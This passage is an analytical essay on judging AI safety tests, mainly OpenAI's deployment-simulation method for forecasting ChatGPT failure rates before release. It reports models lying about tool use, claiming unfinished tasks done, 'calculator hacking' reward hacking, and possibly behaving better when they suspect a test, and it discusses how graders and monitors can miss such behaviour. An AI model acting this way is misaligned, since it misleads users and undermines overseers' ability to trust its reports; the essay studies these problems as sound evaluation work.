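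Jiao and colleagues make a stronger case about Character.AI. A 14-year-old boy talked to one of its characters for months before he killed himself. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a rule, so a benchmark that scores one answer at a time could not detect it. A test of long simulated conversations might, although nobody can simulate several months of a real teenager's life well.

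Recording only one main cause per incident also understates how often the model contributed. The coders chose the cause closest to the harm, and a person misusing a tool is usually closer to the harm than the developer's failure to make the tool refuse. Anyone judging pre-release tests would want to count both causes.

Agreement between coders was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for causes, and the researchers describe these findings as provisional. The coders had the most trouble separating breaches of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. The first pair of causes belongs to the deployment group and the second to the misuse group, so the group totals in the table are probably more reliable than the finer categories.

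For a real comparison with benchmarks, researchers could label the prompts of the main safety benchmarks with the same types of harm, then calculate the share of the 1,331 incidents that involved a type with no prompts. They would also need to know which model each product used and how that model had scored, but the coders didn't record the provider or deployer.

### The same design for system cards

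System cards report tests of a particular model, so they would suit this design better than filings or model cards do. Coders could read the launch-day version of a card and record each risk it mentions, along with the model version tested, the safeguards in place and any failure rate. They would also have to record what the developer had done about each risk, because the interpretation of a later incident depends on it.

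| What the card says about the behaviour | If the released model later does it |
|---|---|
| The developer found it and left it in | Known and shipped |
| The developer found it and reduced it | The fix was incomplete, or the failure is one of those the developer expected to remain |
| The developer tested for it and found nothing | Probably a miss, unless a later update caused it |
| The developer mentioned the risk but no test | Unclear |
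| Nothing | A miss, a finding the developer withheld, or a later change |

A clean test result followed by a failure would be the most informative case for judging the tests, because it shows that the developer tested for the problem and missed it. The studies of filings and model cards don't distinguish such cases, because they treat every mention of a risk alike.

The 24 risk types would be too coarse. A 150-page card probably mentions most of them, so almost every incident would count as foreshadowed. One finer list, an extension of AIAAIC's own scheme, has 69 types of harm, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). But types of harm alone don't describe what the model did. *RiskLens* (2026), a method for finding past incidents relevant to a new product, compares structured descriptions of the product and the incidents. Coders could do something similar by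 recording the kind of request, the conditions and the model's response.

Whether a disclosure matches a later incident can depend on how closely the two must agree. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance. Suppose a stalker later uses the model to find a former partner's address by asking a single question. The finding would count as a match under a rule that requires only the same type of harm, or one that requires the same kind of request, but not under a rule that also requires the same conditions, because the finding concerned long conversations. None of these three rules is obviously correct, so researchers should publish the result under each.

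The coders should not work for the developer. Those who label the card should not see the incidents, because they may then find warnings in it that nobody would have noticed at the time. Language models could do a first pass, but a Claude model would be labelling Anthropic's own card, so using models from several companies and having people check a sample would be sensible. For one card and a few dozen incidents, people could do all the work.

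These studies should also compare each system card with incidents involving a different developer's model. If the warnings in OpenAI's card match 60% of the incidents involving its own model and 58% of those involving Google's, the warnings are mostly generic.

Several of the earlier problems would remain. Incident records would come mainly from the news, and many would not identify the model version. Developers would leave findings out of their cards, and Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only the companies have the user logs, safety incident reports and internal test results that could fill the gaps. Developers who knew researchers were scoring their cards might add a sentence about every conceivable risk, much as companies did with cybersecurity.

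The design also can't produce a catch rate, the share of flaws that a developer finds before release, because flaws the developer has fixed cause no incidents. Suppose a developer finds and reports 20 flaws, misses five, and every flaw left in the released model leads to one incident. If the developer fixes nothing, its card will have reported the flaws behind 20 of 25 incidents, or 80%. If it fixes 15 of them, that share falls to five of ten, or 50%, and if it fixes all 20, the share is zero.

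## Measuring the same failures before and after release

For some failures, a developer can avoid the matching problem by measuring the same behaviour in the same way before and after launch. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for doing this, called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases.

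They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished a task it hasn't done.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose the public is using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave.

1. Staff take a random sample of the messages that users have recently sent to GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
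2. GPT-5.4 writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Staff add any new kinds to the list and freeze a grader for each, meaning a language model with fixed instructions for recognising that behaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
5. After launch, the same graders label a sample of GPT-5.4's real answers, and staff compare the two rates.

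The simulation includes only one answer from GPT-5.4 per conversation, so it can't show how a user would have reacted. In early trials, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

If the harassment grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated answers and later 40 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was too low by a factor of two. Comparing a system card with news stories can't give such a definite result. The grader follows the same instructions both times, so the definition of harassment doesn't change. The sample is random, so it doesn't matter whether a user noticed the failure, complained about it or posted a screenshot. Each rate is a share of a known number of answers, so it wouldn't rise just because more people used ChatGPT.

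The method gives a forecast rate and an observed rate for each behaviour, not a catch rate. The forecast applies only to the version that OpenAI simulated. If OpenAI retrained the model because of a high forecast, it would need to simulate the new version too. Otherwise, a successful repair would look like a forecasting error.

### Which way the rates moved

The simplest question for a launch decision is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions of this with those from Challenging Prompts, the deliberately difficult tests in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI builds these tests from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The tests cover nine of the 11 kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 comparisons over three launches, with GPT-5 used only as a starting point.

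In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

The simulation's lead is a little smaller than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, which therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. The researchers also made nine of the 13 forecasts retrospectively, all except the four for GPT-5.4. When the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the difficult prompts were right in nine of 14 cases and the simulation in eight, though many of those changes may have been chance.

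Failure rates on difficult prompts can also be a poor guide to how failure rates in real use compare across categories. GPT-5.4 failed 0.0% of difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, but about 11 in every 100,000 of its answers in real use broke the same rule. It failed 16.9% of those about graphic violence, yet the rate in real use was only slightly higher, at about 14 in 100,000. OpenAI warns in its system cards that failure rates on difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use.

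The simulation also forecasts how often failures occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 stated invented facts in 322 of 100,000 answers and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in fewer than four. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulation's predictions and the actual rates, and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the predictions.

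### Three hypotheses registered in advance

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real answers, Williams and colleagues publicly registered three hypotheses and how they would test them. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever test turns out to favour their method.

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change from the previous model. The second was that it would forecast them better than the difficult prompts, whose results the researchers converted to rates by fitting a line through the results of three earlier models. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT's answers.

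For the first two, they scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real answers, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)],

and lower is better. They then averaged the differences in score across categories. The *p*-values in the table give the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

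| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| Registered April 20, after release but before anyone saw the results | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections to the two baselines | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

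The first hypothesis failed, because copying GPT-5.2's rates would have worked about as well overall as the simulation. The average depends heavily on a few categories, according to Williams and colleagues' detailed results. The simulation's worst forecast was for invented facts, where it predicted 127 in 100,000 and the real rate rose from 268 to 322. Its best forecast was for lying about tools, such as making up the result of a search, where it predicted 198 and the real rate rose from 65 to 207.

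Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in eight. In the other nine categories, it was closer in only three. But nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterwards puts a baseline that always predicts no change at a disadvantage.

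A developer deciding whether to launch would want to know how often a large forecast change comes true. The simulation forecast that rates in eight categories would differ from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of them moved in the forecast direction. OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models, which should cancel errors common to both.

The second hypothesis has some support, but Williams and colleagues say the result isn't confirmatory, because they found a mistake in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the real rates. Correcting it made those forecasts harder to beat.

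OpenAI made the simulation more realistic only after releasing GPT-5.4, then registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But the forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The later ones are evidence of how well the improved method might work at a future launch.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, which was consistent with the third hypothesis. A behaviour at the 0.003% threshold would appear about 20 times in a sample that size. The researchers assumed their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, but they had only one example to support this.

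### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a failure that appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. This is encouraging because nobody had to anticipate the behaviour and write a test for it. The simulation used conversations from users of the older GPT-5, and the problem appeared only when GPT-5.1 wrote the answers.

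It is also a fairly easy case, because OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this check, and the behaviour was common. In GPT-5.1, calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The researchers call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

GPT-5.4 was forecast to do the same thing in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, when the rate actually more than tripled.

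This case would count as a success if the comparison covered only whether OpenAI knew about calculator hacking. OpenAI had a name for the behaviour, a grader and a forecast, but the forecast would have falsely reassured anyone who relied on it.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real users. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any difference between the simulated and production failure rates must come from the simulated environment or from chance. To see the effect of users asking for different things, they then compared this simulation with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations.

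Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the test environment and ChatGPT's. With a perfect copy, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated answers through different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible, but evidence that the fix worked will have to come from checking OpenAI's next set of forecasts against real use.

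### Rates that change without a new model

Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates varied from week to week within a deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. The weekly variation was larger at the median, but the change between models was larger among the categories that varied most.

Suppose a model's harassment rate drifts between 40 and 70 per 100,000 over several months. If researchers compare its last week with its successor's first week, they might find a large rise or fall even if the two models behave identically. Part of the drift may come from changes in what people ask and part from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt, but the data don't separate these two causes.

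For GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured the actual failure rates between one and three weeks after launch. A fixed window is sensible, but the results may not hold for the following month. The forecasts drew on conversations from a long period, and the researchers now think the most recent ones would probably have been a better guide.

### Failures too rare for the sample

A simulation can only find failures that occur in it. If a failure has probability *r* in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* answers is

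1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 100,000 | Chance in 1 million | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) | 95% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 99% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 30 million |

OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages with samples like those in the study. That limit hardly matters for arithmetic errors, but it could matter a great deal for instructions that help somebody make a weapon.

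It is also hard to estimate how common a failure is from a single case. One case in 100,000 answers is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. The audit may also miss that case, since the researchers assumed reliable detection only with ten or more cases.

Sampling risky conversations more heavily could help researchers measure rare failures. Suppose a one-in-ten-million failure happens only in conversations about chemistry, which make up 1% of the total. Within those conversations it occurs once in 100,000, so a sample of a million would contain about ten cases. Researchers could then divide the rate by 100 to estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions, but it requires some idea of which kinds of conversation are risky.

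The simulation also wouldn't reveal failures that depend on something new. If a model gains the ability to make payments, its predecessor's conversations will contain few requests for payments. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to red teaming, where testers can deliberately create the rare situations that a random sample leaves out.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. Replayed conversations should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real people wrote the requests.

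Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Sign that the model could recognise a test | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% on alignment tests, none on capability tests |
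| The reasoning discusses how somebody will grade or monitor the answer | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first measure can exaggerate the problem with ordinary tests because researchers asked the separate copy to look for signs of a test. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam question or a request for a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 itself might not have considered whether it was being tested. But the other two measures use GPT-5.2's own reasoning, and they also show that simulated conversations are much more like real ones than alignment tests are.

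The simulated figures are slightly lower than the real ones. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models start to suspect they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen less often in a simulation.

Agents are harder to simulate convincingly. An agent may read dozens of files and contact several services before it answers, and the files may have changed since it read them. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model generate the tools' responses instead.

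OpenAI tried this kind of simulation on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. A judge, also a language model, saw a real run and a simulated one and had to identify the real one. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the tool simulator the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

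The result didn't fully carry over to GPT-6 Astra. With a newer judge, the simulated run won 42.6% of the time, according to OpenAI. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. OpenAI gives less weight to the 0.76% figure because several models produced those runs.

The difference between Astra and Sol is still a reason for caution. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73 on the same tasks. Some of this drop could be because Astra behaved better when it suspected a test. OpenAI still found a drop of about 57% after excluding every task in which either model voiced suspicion, which makes this explanation less likely. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

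### Errors the comparison cannot show

Using the same grader before and after launch makes the two rates comparable, but an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is right. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both samples, the forecast may match the measured post-launch rate even though both rates are half their true values.

OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but it wrote their instructions, and its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies them. Independent reviewers could label a few hundred answers from before the launch and a few hundred from after it, including some that the graders had passed. This would show whether the graders miss many failures, at least of the more common kinds.

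Some graders also need to read the model's reasoning. For example, an answer counts as an invented fact if the reasoning shows that the model doesn't believe what it tells the user. If a later model wrote down less of its reasoning, the measured rate would fall even if the model was no more honest.

The study also excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Codex too, except in the separate experiment on employees' tasks. People who choose a Temporary Chat may well be discussing more sensitive subjects, so the rates could be different there.

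Changes to the method can also prevent a developer from checking its forecasts after release. OpenAI published simulation forecasts in its system card for GPT-5.5 but never validated them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation had changed so much that a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates was no longer feasible. Keeping a copy of the old software and graders would avoid this problem.

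In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of answers, up from 0.05%) and bad responses about mental health roughly 40% less often (0.02%, down from 0.03%). It used a fairly loose statistical test, with up to a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, so even if nothing had changed, about one category in ten could appear to show a real change.

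These forecasts are specific enough to turn out wrong, which is rare in a system card. They cover the model's output before any filtering, so users may see fewer failures than forecast. OpenAI wrote in July that it would prioritize checking such forecasts in future cards. The model safety section of the Astra card, published in September, contains neither a check of the July forecasts nor new ones for ChatGPT.

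### A version for outsiders

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is useful but fairly weak, considering that OpenAI's staff used the same graders for WildChat and the real conversations.

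In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had written the conversations more than a year before the model existed. An outsider with WildChat and a good audit might therefore have found the problem.

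The method worked much less well for agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the final answer alone doesn't show how unsure the model was.

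Researchers can also use WildChat to compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag apparent misalignment in the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97).

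The agreement is hard to interpret because WildChat contains mostly everyday requests, while Petri's scenarios try to provoke deception and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects serious cases, or that common faults such as overconfidence may largely determine Petri's scores. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

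Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a replication of deployment simulation yet. Outsiders could use WildChat to forecast a new model's failure rates as soon as they have access to it. To check the forecasts, they would need the developer to run the same graders on its real conversations and publish the rates, including those for any behaviour the outsiders had added to the list.
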